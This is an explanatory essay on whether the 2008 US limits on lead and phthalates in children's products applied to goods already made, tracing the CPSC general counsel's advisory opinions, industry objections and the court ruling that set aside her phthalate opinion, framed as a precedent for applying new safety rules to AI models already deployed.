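# Should new safety rules reach AI models already in use? The precedent of the 2008 US limits on lead and phthalates in children's products

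## What did the 2008 law on lead and phthalates in children's products require?

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA), which became US law on 14 August 2008, limited lead and phthalates, a family of plastic softeners, in children's products. It did not say plainly whether the limits covered existing stock, meaning goods already made but not yet sold to a consumer, such as those in warehouses or in shops that had paid for them. A new safety rule can stop the sale of existing stock, or it can let that stock sell out and apply only to goods made afterwards. Lawmakers had not clearly chosen between these options, so agency lawyers and judges had to.

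The same question arises for AI models. A developer may release a model, and other firms may build products on it, well before a legislature decides what tests or safeguards to require. The legislature must also decide whether the requirements apply only to later models or also to deployed models, meaning those already available to the public or to customers when the requirements take effect.

### The recalls of 2007

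The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for the safety of household and children's products. In the summer of 2007, it began announcing recalls of toys made by some of the best-known toy companies. The CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Licensed Character Toys Due to Lead Poisoning Hazard* (2007) covered about 967,000 toys, including Sesame Street and Dora the Explorer characters, whose surface paint could contain too much lead. A month later, the CPSC's *Mattel Recalls Various Barbie Accessory Toys* (2007) covered about 675,000 more.

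Robert Adler, then a CPSC commissioner, wrote in *Statement on Lead Regulation Under the CPSIA* (2010) that there were eventually over one hundred recalls, covering roughly 20 million Chinese-made toys with high levels of lead. Other totals from the period are larger because they include other hazards or products. Consumer Reports' *Still Not Safe* gave a total of more than 25 million toys for the agency's 2007 fiscal year, including toys with small magnets and other dangers. The CCB Journal, repeating CPSC figures, reported 472 recalls and nearly 110 million units for consumer products of every kind.

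Adler traced the law's beginnings to magnets rather than lead. In May 2007 the *Chicago Tribune* published an investigation into the death of a young boy who had swallowed magnets from a toy, and alleged that the CPSC had lacked the resources to follow up earlier reports of injuries. The agency's staff had fallen from 978 in 1980 to 393 in 2007, according to Bruce Mulock's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2009), a report for the Congressional Research Service. The lead recalls then turned this complaint about the agency into national alarm. The House passed the CPSIA by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3.

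*Banned hazardous products*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bans toys with lead-containing paint if they were made after 27 February 1978, so the toys that Mattel recalled in 2007 were already illegal when they left the factory. The CPSIA went further and limited the lead in a product's material, such as its plastic or metal, as well as in its paint. A toy that was lawful when it was made in 2008 could therefore be over the limit in February 2009 without having changed. In November 2008 the law firm Brown & Gidding, which represented manufacturers and importers, wrote to Cheryl Falvey (2008), the CPSC's general counsel, that almost nobody had tested existing stock for lead in the material, because no federal rule had required it.

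### The two substances

Lead damages the nervous system. Adler wrote that even low levels are associated with learning disabilities, hyperactivity, impaired hearing and brain damage. Health authorities have repeatedly lowered the level they consider a concern. The US Centers for Disease Control set its level at 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood in 1971 and had lowered it to 10 by 1991. Experts commonly say that there is no known safe level. Adler took this to mean that researchers have found harm at the lowest levels they can measure and do not know whether lower levels are harmful.

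Children are more exposed than adults and more easily hurt because they put things in their mouths, their guts tend to absorb more of what they swallow, and their nervous systems are still developing. Lead also builds up in the body. Its half-life in blood is about 35 days, but it stays in bone for years.

Phthalates make plastic soft, and manufacturers used them in bath toys, teethers, bibs and dolls, Judge Paul Gardephe (2009) explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the lawsuit over the phthalate limits. The chemicals leach steadily out of the plastic, and a child can take them in through the mouth or skin, or by breathing or swallowing dust containing them. They interfere with the production of sex hormones, including testosterone. Gardephe took this account from the environmental and consumer groups that had brought the suit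 and from a physician's declaration, and the CPSC did not contest it for the purposes of the case. The evidence for several of the most serious effects he listed, such as genital birth defects, came from animal studies.

### The limits and their dates

Congress wrote the lead limits in parts per million (ppm) by weight and the phthalate limits in per cent. One tenth of one per cent is 1,000 ppm.

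| Substance | Products covered | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in any part of the product | All products designed mainly for children of 12 or younger | 600 ppm | 10 February 2009 |
| | | 300 ppm | 14 August 2009 |
| | | 100 ppm, if feasible | 14 August 2011 |
| Lead in paint | Paint, toys and other children's articles, furniture | 90 ppm (previously 600) | 14 August 2009 |
| Phthalates DEHP, DBP and BBP | Children's toys and child care articles | 0.1 per cent, permanently | 10 February 2009 |
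| Phthalates DINP, DIDP and DnOP | Toys that fit in a child's mouth, and child care articles | 0.1 per cent, provisionally | 10 February 2009 |

A metal part weighing 100 grams could contain up to 60 milligrams of lead in the spring of 2009, 30 that autumn and 10 from August 2011. The limit applied to each part separately, so a single valve or battery terminal could make a whole vehicle fail. The lead section, codified as *Children's products containing lead; lead paint rule* (2009), exempted parts that a child cannot reach, but paint or plating did not count as a barrier. The CPSC could exclude a material only if scientific evidence showed that its lead would not result in the absorption of "any lead into the human body". A pending request for an exemption did not delay the limits.

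The last step, to 100 ppm, depended on what the act called technological feasibility. The limit would take effect unless the CPSC found, after a hearing, that some product or category could not meet it. In that case, the agency had to set the lowest feasible limit below 300 ppm. A limit counted as feasible if even one complying product in the same category was on the market. The CPSC applies the 100 ppm limit today, along with the 90 ppm limit for paint.

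The phthalate limits covered fewer goods than the lead limits, applying only to toys and child care articles. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* (2009) defines a toy as a product meant for a child of 12 or younger to play with, and a child care article as one that helps children of 3 or younger to sleep, feed, suck or teethe. Shoes and most clothes met neither definition, so only the lead limits covered them. Congress banned DEHP, DBP and BBP permanently because nobody seriously disputed that they are toxic. It limited the other three phthalates before an expert panel had reviewed them, and required the CPSC to decide by regulation after the review whether to keep the restriction.

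### Bans and standards

Congress attached the new limits to two older statutes, and it attached lead to one and phthalates to the other.

The CPSC has administered the Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 since Congress created the agency. Margaret Mikyung Lee (2008), in *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, wrote that the 1960 act requires warning labels on dangerous household substances and bans those that a label cannot make safe enough. Under this act, a toy is a banned hazardous substance if it contains a hazardous substance that a child can get at. The CPSIA put every children's product above the lead limit into that category.

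The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 established the CPSC and gave it general power over consumer products. Its main instrument is the "consumer product safety rule", which *Consumer Product Safety*, a chapter of the U.S. Code, defines as either a standard or a ban. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, a standard consists of requirements for how a product performs, or for the markings and warnings that go with it. A ban removes the product from the market, and the CPSC may impose one by rule only if it finds that no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. Congress placed the phthalate limits under the 1972 act and provided that they "shall be considered consumer product safety standards".

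That label mattered because of the inventory exception in section 2058(g)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, under which a standard "shall be applicable only to consumer products manufactured after the effective date". The exception mentions standards but not bans, and the 1960 act has no equivalent.

The distinction between a standard and a ban makes some sense, but it does not by itself settle whether a rule covers products already made. A standard governs how manufacturers make future products, since existing ones can't be made differently, whereas the CPSC bans a product when it has concluded that no version would be safe enough. Yet the ban on lead paint applies only to goods made after a date in 1978, because its drafters wrote that date into it. Congress's 2022 ban on inclined sleepers and padded crib bumpers for infants applies "regardless of the date of manufacture".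 Neither the lead section nor the phthalate section of the CPSIA contained either kind of wording.

### A toy made in January and sold in March

Suppose a factory finishes a toy car in January 2009, with 800 ppm of lead in its axles, and a shop sells it in March. The 600 ppm limit takes effect on 10 February.

A sale-date rule forbids selling non-compliant goods after a set date, no matter when they were made. The shop would break such a rule by selling the car in March, although it could have legally sold the same car on 9 February. It may break the rule even without a sale, because the 1972 act defines distribution in commerce to include holding goods for sale. A manufacture-date rule covers only goods made after the set date, so the shop could legally sell the car in March, or even in 2012. Both rules would ban an identical car finished in March.

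The difference between the two rules grows as the limit falls. The January car, with 400 ppm of lead in its axles, meets the first limit but not the second. The shop therefore has until 13 August 2009 to sell it under a sale-date rule, but has no deadline under a manufacture-date rule.

A rule that applies by date of sale gets the hazard out of shops sooner, but whoever holds the goods when it takes effect bears the loss. A rule that applies by date of manufacture avoids that loss, but families go on buying the old toys until the stock runs out, and factories have a reason to produce as much as they can before the deadline. The 1972 act therefore lets the CPSC forbid stockpiling, which means making or importing goods significantly faster between a rule's announcement and its effective date than before the announcement. The CPSIA extended that power to bans under the agency's other statutes,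 including the one that now governed lead.

### What an advisory opinion is

At a CPSC public meeting on 4 September 2008, firms asked which kind of rule they faced. Nancy Nord, the acting chairman, referred the question about lead to the general counsel, who answered in an advisory opinion, a statement of how the agency's chief lawyer reads the law. Falvey (2008), in *Retroactive Application of the CPSIA to Inventory*, noted on the first page that the commissioners had not approved the opinion and could change it. The CPSC posted a similar warning for its whole online collection of such opinions.

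To make a regulation, the agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take public comments and adopt a final text. Under the case law of the time, courts upheld the agency's reading of an unclear statute in a regulation if that reading was reasonable. Gardephe held that an opinion letter, by contrast, deserved respect only so far as it had the "power to persuade".

The opinions still mattered a great deal to a company with a full warehouse, because they were the best available guide to what the CPSC would treat as illegal. But a company that relied on them could still be sued, because the CPSIA also let state attorneys general enforce the law. Mulock pointed out that the CPSC could not stop them from suing, even where it had decided to hold off on enforcement itself.

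In an opinion dated 12 September 2008, Falvey concluded that the lead limits would apply to any product sold after their effective date, even if it was made earlier. On 17 November she concluded that the phthalate limits would apply only to products made after their effective date, but a federal court set that opinion aside in February 2009, five days before the limits took effect. In 2011 Congress made the 100 ppm lead limit apply only to newly made goods.

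## Why did the agency's lawyer conclude that the lead limits covered goods already made?

Falvey based the conclusion of 12 September 2008 mainly on two provisions of the CPSIA. One classed children's products above the lead limit as banned hazardous substances, and the other made it unlawful to sell any banned hazardous substance. Neither provision mentioned when a product was made. Falvey also drew arguments from what Congress had left out of the act, and weighed them against signs that Congress had wanted a gradual change.

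On 4 November, Michael Brown of the law firm Brown & Gidding asked Falvey to reconsider her memorandum (Falvey 2008). He challenged almost every step in it and wanted the CPSC to apply the limits only to products made after 10 February 2009. Falvey refused to change her position on 14 November.

### From the ban to the shop shelf

Falvey started from the Supreme Court's rule that a statute's wording is ordinarily conclusive unless Congress has clearly expressed a contrary intention. Under the lead section, a children's product with more than 600 ppm of lead "shall be treated as a banned hazardous substance" from 10 February 2009. Another section of the CPSIA rewrote the 1972 act's list of prohibited acts. Falvey pointed out that the new list prohibited selling such a substance or offering it for sale, and separately prohibited making it for sale, distributing it or importing it.

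A toy car finished in January 2009 with 800 ppm of lead in its axles would become a banned hazardous substance on 10 February, because the only test is how much lead it contains. A shop could not legally sell it in March. Falvey wrote that the ban would apply "regardless of the date of manufacture". The law's list of prohibited acts supports her reading, because it makes selling a separate offence from manufacturing, so a shopkeeper who has never manufactured anything can still break the law by selling a banned product.

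This is the strongest part of her case because it relies on words that Congress wrote. Brown replied that she had used the wrong list of offences. The Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 has its own list, and he argued that it should prevail because a specific provision normally overrides a general one. That list forbids introducing a banned hazardous substance into interstate commerce, or receiving one in interstate commerce and then delivering it to someone else. The toy car was lawful when the shop received it in January, and the supplier, not the shop, introduced it into commerce. On this reading, the shop could sell the car in March without breaking the 1960 act. Brown also argued that Falvey's approach would mean the new statute had repealed an old one without saying so, which courts presume a new statute does not do.

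Brown's ingenious argument conflicts with the wording of the 2008 amendment. Congress named banned hazardous substances in the 1972 act's list and made selling them an offence. Both lists can apply at once, since an act can be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another. Brown's reading also didn't produce the rule he wanted. It protected goods that had entered commerce before 10 February, but not those still in the factory's warehouse. In a footnote he called these "a harder question" and said it would be arbitrary to treat them differently.

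### What Congress left out

Falvey next pointed to the CPSIA's requirement that independent laboratories test children's products, which covers only products "manufactured more than 90 days after" the CPSC publishes its requirements for accrediting the laboratories. The lead section has no such phrase. Courts generally assume that Congress acts on purpose when it includes words in one section and omits them from another, so Falvey thought the omission seemed intentional. She also noted that Congress had let the CPSC allow a 180-day grace period for catalogues printed before a new warning requirement. Congress had evidently considered existing stock, at least of catalogues, but had offered nothing similar for toys containing lead.

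Brown reasonably replied that the act also required manufacturers to certify that their products met existing safety rules, and that Congress put no date of manufacture in that requirement either. By Falvey's logic, regulated products already in a warehouse on 12 November 2008 would have needed certificates. Yet the CPSC's staff had said that the duty covered only products made after that date. The two omissions aren't quite alike, because a manufacturer would naturally issue a certificate when it makes the goods, whereas a ban on sales binds shops too. But the agency treated a missing date as deliberate in one section and read a date into another, and Falvey's refusal did not explain why.

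Brown also made the reverse argument. Congress had expressly applied new crib standards to cribs already in use, so it would have done the same for lead if it had wanted the limits to reach existing goods. Falvey had anticipated this in a footnote. Crib standards come under the 1972 act, whose inventory exception would have limited them to new cribs if Congress had not said otherwise. The lead limits had no such exception to override.

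More generally, he argued that Congress's silence may mean nothing. Its members may have failed to consider the issue or agreed to disagree, and they had been hurrying to finish the bill before their August recess. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouse holes", meaning that it does not make very large changes through vague or minor provisions. He considered a ban on selling goods that had been lawful the day before to be a very large change.

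The lack of an inventory exception in the 1960 act is better evidence for Falvey's reading than the missing date, because it has a legal effect whatever Congress intended. Congress had extended the 1972 act's list of prohibited acts, but not its inventory exception, to bans under the agency's other statutes, so manufacturers could not rely on the exception. This ruled out one objection to Falvey's reading but did not prove that the ban covered existing stock, since a court might still presume that a new rule applies only to new goods.

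Brown replied that rules under the 1960 act applied prospectively anyway. Federal law defines a rule as a statement of "future effect", and as he recalled, the CPSC had always or almost always applied rules under the act that way. He also cited the CPSC's power under the act to seek the recall of a banned hazardous substance even if it was not banned when sold. He thought Congress had provided recalls for older goods because bans generally covered newer ones. But this power seems to support Falvey's argument more than his. Her whole argument rests on the premise that a ban can change the status of a product that already exists, and that must be true if the CPSC can recall, as a banned hazardous substance, a toy that was lawful when sold.

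One of her supporting points was weak. The new list of prohibited acts took effect in September 2008, well before the first lead limit, and she suggested that Congress might have chosen this order so that the limits would cover existing goods. But the list also applied to many other rules that the CPSC enforces, so Congress had reason to bring it in early whatever it intended for lead.

### A limit that kept falling

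Falvey's first argument against her own reading was based on the schedule. The limit would fall from 600 ppm to 300 after six months, which suggested to her that manufacturers could rely on the first limit while they worked out how to meet the second. Congress seemed to want an orderly transition. She quoted Senator Hutchison, who had told the Senate that the standards would "give manufacturers time to adapt, without compromising safety".

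Yet she also applied her conclusion to the later limits, so stock that met one limit could become unsaleable at the next. Brown argued that this defeated the purpose of lowering the limit in steps, because no retailer would order toys that it might have to destroy or send back six months later. Shops would demand toys that met the 100 ppm limit at once, making the gradual schedule "essentially obsolete". Courts try not to read a statute in a way that leaves part of it without effect.

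He had a point about the first step, since six months is a short time to make, ship and sell a toy. His argument is weaker for the second step, because two years separated the 300 ppm limit from the 100 ppm limit, and the CPSC could still find that some products could not meet the lower limit. Even the first step would let a shop clear goods with between 300 and 600 ppm of lead during the spring and summer of 2009. So the schedule still had some purpose under a sale-date rule, although it gave firms much less room than it would have under a manufacture-date rule. Hutchison's remark is consistent with either rule, because six months' notice also gives firms time to adapt.

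Falvey extended her reasoning to the 90 ppm limit for paint, which was due to take effect in August 2009. Brown objected that manufacturers had to certify goods made after 12 November 2008 as meeting the old 600 ppm paint limit, and that those certificates would be worthless nine months later unless the paint also met the new one. But the way Congress lowered the limit arguably favours Falvey. The CPSIA required the CPSC to replace one number in its existing paint regulation, which already covered goods made after February 1978. If the regulation is read literally, the new limit applied to all goods made since then.

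She also took the restriction on stockpiling as a sign of an orderly transition, presumably because such a restriction is most useful when a rule applies only to goods made after a certain date. The inference is weak for lead, because the restriction covers bans under the agency's other statutes generally, and some of those bans apply only to new goods.

### Lawn darts, candlewicks and dive sticks

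The 1960 act does not specify whether a ban covers existing stock, so the CPSC had decided the matter one ban at a time. Falvey compared three of these decisions. She said that each differed in relevant ways from the lead limits and that none settled the question, and she concluded only that bans under the act can cover existing goods. The rules support that conclusion less than she thought.

Lawn darts are heavy pointed darts for a garden game, and they had punctured people's skulls. The CPSC (1988) voted 2 to 0 to ban them after deciding that voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were not working. The ban, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), took effect on 19 December 1988 and covers "all lawn darts in the chain of distribution on or after that date", which plainly includes existing stock. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ban of Hazardous Lawn Darts* (2014) lists the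 1972 act as the authority for this ban, and lawn darts intended for children fall under a separate ban based on the 1960 act. The CPSC had therefore banned existing stock before, but this ban is poor evidence of how bans under the 1960 act work.

Falvey misread the candlewick ban. She wrote that the CPSC had decided in 2003 that "inventory would not be usable" after the effective date. The rule, CPSC's *Metal-Cored Candlewicks Containing Lead and Candles With Such Wicks* (2003), covers only wicks and candles "manufactured or imported on or after October 15, 2003", so finished candles already in American shops were outside the ban. CPSC's *Candles Business Guidance* gives the same cut-off today. The unusable inventory was wick that candle makers had not yet used. They would have to scrap it, because any new candle they made with it after that date would be banned. The CPSC also told firms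 that they could use the six months before the effective date to run down their stocks. Brown pointed out the date of manufacture in a footnote to his letter, but Falvey's refusal did not mention it.

She was right that the third ban did not cover existing stock. Dive sticks are pool toys, and rigid ones that stand upright on the bottom had impaled at least nine children who sat, fell or jumped onto them in shallow water. CPSC's *Dive Sticks* (2001) banned these sticks if they entered the chain of distribution on or after 6 April 2001, thirty days after publication. Few if any were still for sale by then, because 15 manufacturers and importers had agreed to recalls in June 1999. The CPSC also expected that firms could easily redesign the sticks, and buyers could choose other toys such as dive rings. Brown added a ban on infant cushions, which technically covered existing stock, although all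 12 known manufacturers had already withdrawn their cushions.

This history mostly supports Brown's claim that the CPSC rarely used the 1960 act against goods already on sale. But it doesn't show what Congress meant in 2008. The CPSC stated in its candlewick and dive stick rules which goods were exempt, and Congress wrote nothing similar for lead.

### "On balance"

Falvey was cautious in both her arguments and her conclusion. She introduced arguments on both sides with "it can be argued", and wrote that "on balance, it appears" that the 600 ppm limit applies to existing stock. She expected courts to take "a demanding approach" to the question, and claimed only that the act "read as a whole suggests" her answer. But in the next sentence she stated without qualification that products over the limit "must come off the shelves no later than February 10, 2009".

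Falvey treated the limits as retroactive and cited Supreme Court decisions, including *Bowen* and *Landgraf*, that require Congress to make such a purpose clear. That requirement is hard to reconcile with her cautious conclusion, which she reached only on balance. Brown based his letter on this problem, arguing that when a statute gives conflicting signs of Congress's purpose, the presumption against retroactive laws should prevail. Under the test Falvey had chosen, he had the better argument. Her reading is more secure if forbidding a future sale is not retroactive, but she did not examine that possibility.

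Brown also asked Falvey to weigh the consequences. He cited a 1991 guide to federal rulemaking that listed factors for deciding when an agency may apply a rule retroactively, including how much people had relied on the old rule and how heavy the burden would be. In her reply of 14 November, Falvey acknowledged that the economic impact could be significant, but wrote that Congress's language "does not permit me the flexibility to take into consideration the policy issues". She restated the ban and the prohibition on sale, and otherwise referred him to her September opinion.

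Her tone was much firmer than two months earlier, although she offered no new argument. Her refusal to weigh costs is still defensible. In September she had explained that the CPSC would ordinarily study stocks, testing and financial effects, and balance them against the hazard, before deciding whether a rule covered inventory. For lead, however, Congress had set the dates itself, and an unclear statute does not give the agency's lawyer the authority to settle its meaning by weighing costs.

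Falvey suggested that Brown's client petition the Commission if it could not comply. This was little help to a firm with a warehouse full of untested goods, because the exemptions were narrow and a pending request did not delay the limits.

Brown had also raised the phthalate limits in a footnote. Congress had prohibited sales of products over those limits after 10 February 2009, but it had also called the limits consumer product safety standards, which made them subject to the exception for existing inventory. Brown thought this contradiction ruled out applying them to existing stock. Falvey agreed with him about phthalates three days after turning him down on lead.

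## Why did a court reject her opposite conclusion on phthalates?

To resolve the contradiction in the phthalate section, Falvey relied on the label "consumer product safety standards" and concluded that existing stock could still be sold after 10 February 2009. Judge Paul Gardephe of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York relied instead on the prohibition of sales and set her opinion aside on 5 February 2009.

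### The opinion of 17 November

On Thursday 13 November 2008, the law firm Arent Fox wrote to the CPSC on behalf of several anonymous wholesalers and retailers. It asked the agency to reconsider its position on lead and to let the industry "sell through any inventory" that exceeded the phthalate limits. Falvey replied the following Monday. She again refused to change her position on lead but agreed to the request on phthalates. Gardephe set out her three reasons for agreeing.

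Her main reason was that Congress had labeled the limits a standard, so she applied the inventory exception to them as she would to any other standard. According to Crowell & Moring's client summary, *CPSC General Counsel States that Phthalates Bans Do Not Apply Retroactively* (2008), she took the label to mean that Congress wanted to keep the process consistent with past practice under the 1972 act.

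She also noted that Congress could have regulated phthalates under the 1960 act, as it did lead. That act has no inventory exception, so she inferred that Congress wanted a different result for phthalates.

Finally, she wrote that applying the limits to existing stock would be retroactive and so required clear language from Congress, which she did not find. Much of the stock dated from before anyone in Congress or the CPSC had indicated that phthalates would be restricted.

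After a given date, the phthalate section itself forbids selling products that exceed its limits. For lead, Falvey had to combine the ban with a separate list of prohibited acts to reach the same prohibition. Yet because of a label, she exempted existing stock from the phthalate limits, which Congress had tied more directly to sales.

The Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA) told the CPSC that it agreed with the opinion, citing the same label and exception. Nancy Nord, the acting chairman, publicly confirmed Falvey's view the next day, and the agency repeated it on its website on 4 December.

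### Objections from Congress and the states

Barbara Boxer, a senator from California who had written the phthalate provision with Dianne Feinstein, asked Falvey on 21 November to withdraw the opinion immediately. In her letter (Senator Barbara Boxer's office, 2008), she quoted the prohibition on sales and wrote that Congress had intended to cover products made before and after the act became law, and that any other interpretation had "no basis in fact". Feinstein and Representatives Henry Waxman and Janice Schakowsky sent a similar letter three days later.

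These letters are poor evidence of what Congress enacted, though they are a good guide to what the provision's supporters wanted. Courts generally give little weight to what legislators say about a statute after passing it, because the other members did not vote on those explanations. Gardephe mentioned the letters as background and did not rely on them.

California's attorney general complained instead that Falvey had ignored state law. California had its own limits on the same six phthalates, in force from 1 January 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his letter, he argued that the federal limits left California's in force both where the two overlapped, because they were identical, and for products that only California covered. If he was right, a shop in California could not sell its old stock without legal risk, even if Falvey had read the federal act correctly.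 The Congressional Research Service was less sure that the state laws would survive, because the federal limits appeared to override them wherever they did not provide identical protection.

Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, also asked the CPSC to state that no retailer could sell the products after 10 February. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, formally petitioned the agency on 2 December to revoke the opinion. The agency replied that it would need 30 days to decide whether the request counted as a petition and another 180 to prepare a briefing for the commissioners, by which time the limits would long since have taken effect. The NRDC and the consumer group Public Citizen sued on 4 December.

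The opinion carried the CPSC's usual warning that the commissioners had not approved it and that the agency might replace it at any time. Such a warning can sometimes protect an agency lawyer's letter from court review, because judges review only final decisions. The groups' opening brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bernard, Colangelo and colleagues, 2008), argued that Nord's statement and the website had made the letter the agency's settled position. It added that courts review regulations even though agencies can change those too. The CPSC did not contest the groups' right to have a court review its interpretation.

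### "Offer for sale"

Gardephe began with the prohibition, which made it unlawful from 10 February 2009 to "offer for sale" or "distribute in commerce" any toy or child care article over the limits. The federal appeals court above him had held that Congress generally uses "any" to cover every variety of the thing it names. Congress had also put "Prohibition on sale" in the section's heading. He concluded that the ordinary meaning of these words covered all such products, whenever they were made, unless another provision created an exception.

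The groups supported this reading by citing a law that Congress had passed less than a month before the CPSIA. That law required child-resistant caps on each portable gasoline container "manufactured on or after that date", and a 1990 law on garage door openers used the same phrase. Congress evidently knew how to write a manufacture-date rule, since it had written one in July 2008, but it left the phrase out of the CPSIA in August.

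The CPSC replied that the wording on sales was standard. The 1972 act's general list of prohibited acts also forbids firms to offer for sale or distribute products that break a safety standard, yet shops can ordinarily sell old stock under that list. The CPSC argued that the same words in the phthalate section should therefore have the same limited effect.

Gardephe disagreed. Read literally, the general list does cover old stock. Shops can usually sell old stock only because the list bans the sale of products that break an *applicable* rule and, under a separate inventory exception, a standard does not apply to older products. The wording about sales has its normal meaning in both places, so the CPSC still had to show that the exception applied to phthalates.

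His answer is convincing, though the groups claimed more than they needed to. Their *Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bernard, Colangelo and colleagues, 2009) argued that the CPSC's reading would effectively delete the words "offer for sale" from the statute. The reading narrowed the prohibition on sales but did not remove it. A shop that sold a non-compliant toy made in March 2009 would still break the law, whereas without the words "offer for sale" only the factory or importer would.

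The agency's weakest argument was that Congress had chosen the word "prohibition" rather than "ban". Gardephe cited a dictionary that defines the verb "ban" as to prohibit, and noted that Falvey herself had written on 25 November that the section "permanently bans three specific types of phthalates".

### Whose standards does the exception cover?

The CPSC's best argument was that the inventory exception does not distinguish between standards written by the agency and those written by Congress. Courts normally assume that a term has the same meaning throughout a statute.

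Gardephe replied that the CPSC had isolated one sentence from a long section about its own procedures. Section 2058 is headed "Procedure for consumer product safety rules". Bernard and colleagues went through its nine subsections, which, among other things, require the agency to publish a proposal, hear comments, weigh costs against benefits, defer to an adequate voluntary standard and respond to petitions. None of these duties could apply to Congress. The exception comes at the end of a paragraph on how the CPSC chooses an effective date, but Congress had already chosen the date for phthalates.

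He also pointed out that if the whole section applied, the CPSC could have repealed limits that Congress had just enacted, because one subsection lets the agency amend or revoke any consumer product safety rule. At the hearing the CPSC's lawyers agreed that parts of the section obviously did not apply to the phthalate limits.

This concession damaged the agency's case but did not defeat it. The CPSC needed only one sentence of the section, the exception, which describes which products a standard covers. Most of the section sets out what the agency must do when it makes a rule. The exception makes sense no matter who wrote the standard, so a court could apply it to phthalates without letting the CPSC repeal an act of Congress.

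The history of the exception favours Gardephe, however. The CPSC cited a 1972 House report, which explained that because of the exception "the Commission could not establish a retroactive effective date" for a standard. That passage describes a limit on the new agency's power, under a heading about administrative procedures. Gardephe thought the report revealed little about what Congress wanted in 2008, but it does suggest that the exception was never meant to restrict later Congresses.

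The CPSC also replied that Congress could have expressly excluded section 2058 for phthalates if it wanted to avoid the exception, as it had for gasoline containers, garage door openers and bicycle helmets. Gardephe noted that in those laws Congress had either treated a standard as if the CPSC had issued it or told the CPSC to issue one. Congress had a reason to exclude the section's procedures there because they would otherwise have applied. It had no such reason for the phthalate limits if the section did not cover them.

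Some of his other arguments are weaker. He observed that the 1972 act describes a standard as performance or labelling requirements, whereas the phthalate section also makes conduct unlawful and sets its own effective date. But Congress wrote that the limits "shall be considered" standards, and a legislature uses that phrase mainly for things that would not otherwise qualify. He also gave weight to the phthalate section's place in the U.S. Code, beside the provisions on banned products rather than those on standards. But the Code's editors usually decide where to put a free-standing section of a new act, so its position shows little about what Congress intended.

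### What the label was for

Gardephe still had to explain why Congress had used the label. He found the explanation in the subsection's heading, "Treatment as consumer product safety standards; effect on State laws". One of the subsection's two sentences contains the label, and the other preserves state rules on the chemicals that manufacturers use instead of phthalates.

Under the 1972 act, a federal standard overrides different state requirements for the same risk from the same product. Several states already restricted phthalates, and some of their laws went further than the CPSIA. Washington's law covered children's cosmetics, jewellery, car seats and clothing as well as toys. By calling its limits standards, Congress left the states free to regulate phthalates in products the federal limits did not cover. Waxman had told the House he was pleased with this result.

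The CPSC answered that the 1960 act also overrides state law, so Congress could have used that act if state law had been its only concern. Bernard and colleagues replied with the good point that the 1960 act overrides state requirements for the same *substance*, which might have cancelled Washington's limits on phthalates in jewellery and car seats, while the 1972 act overrides only requirements for the same product. Congress therefore had a reason unrelated to existing stock to treat phthalates differently from lead, which also weakens Falvey's second reason.

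Even so, Congress called the limits standards "under the Consumer Product Safety Act", and the inventory exception is part of that act. Congress did not say that they were standards only for the purpose of state law. The heading shows what Congress was probably thinking about, but it does not prove that Congress wanted no other consequences.

A comparison with section 106 of the CPSIA is stronger evidence. Congress adopted general toy safety standards there and provided that they would be considered standards "issued by the Commission under section 2058". In section 108, which covers phthalates, Congress also called the limits standards but left out those words. Gardephe applied the presumption that Falvey had used for lead, that Congress omits words on purpose, and concluded that Congress did not want the phthalate limits treated as if the CPSC had issued them.

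Gardephe recorded no direct answer from the agency. It could have replied that Congress assembled the bill in a hurry and that different drafters may have chosen different words without intending a different meaning. That is possible, but the omission is harder to dismiss as an accident because the missing words address the point in dispute, which is whether Congress's own standard should follow the rules for the agency's standards.

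The CPSC instead compared the phthalates section with the section on cribs, which made it unlawful to "place in the stream of commerce" a crib that did not meet the standard. The agency took this phrase to be the act's only reference to existing stock. Gardephe could not see how it covered existing stock if "distribute in commerce" did not. Feinstein had also told the Senate that the crib section dealt with second-hand cribs rather than new ones waiting to be sold.

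He then returned to Falvey's argument that Congress had not used the 1960 act. Her argument assumed that a ban under that act always covers existing stock, but she had acknowledged in her September memorandum that the CPSC had sometimes let old stock be sold. The two acts also differ in their penalties and in whether private citizens can sue to enforce them, so Congress could have preferred one to the other for many reasons. Congress also had not decided against a ban, since it had told the CPSC to consider declaring products with phthalates banned hazardous products once an expert panel had studied them.

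The lawsuit did not concern lead, so Gardephe did not rule on it. But his reasoning supports Falvey's earlier conclusion about lead, because Congress had prohibited the sale of banned hazardous substances and no inventory exception applied to them. His reasoning also implies that she should have reached the same conclusion about phthalates.

### Six months to clear the shelves

After deciding the case on the wording, Gardephe checked the result against the aims of the 1972 act, which include protecting the public from unreasonable risks and helping consumers compare the safety of products. At the hearing on 2 February, the CPSC's lawyers conceded that the amount of existing stock was "huge", that under their reading shops could sell it indefinitely, and that shoppers would not be able to tell which products met the limits.

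No rule required a label for phthalates, so a parent choosing a bath toy in 2010 would have had to guess whether it came from a factory's old stock. The uncertainty would have affected compliant toys too, because shoppers could not have recognised them. Several parents in the two groups said this in statements to the court, which also helped the groups show that the opinion harmed their members.

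The CPSC responded that a statute's purpose "is not dispositive" and that the phthalate section was a compromise. According to Bernard and colleagues, the agency cited no evidence in its brief that the compromise had involved existing stock. Senator John Sununu and Representative Joe Barton had both described a different compromise, over which phthalates to ban permanently and which to ban provisionally.

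A better response would have been that the inventory exception is part of the same act whose aims Gardephe cited. The exception lets shops sell unlabelled older products whenever the CPSC issues an ordinary standard, so Congress had accepted these disadvantages for agency standards since 1972. The act's general aims support covering existing stock, but they do not by themselves show that Congress refused to make the usual exception for phthalates.

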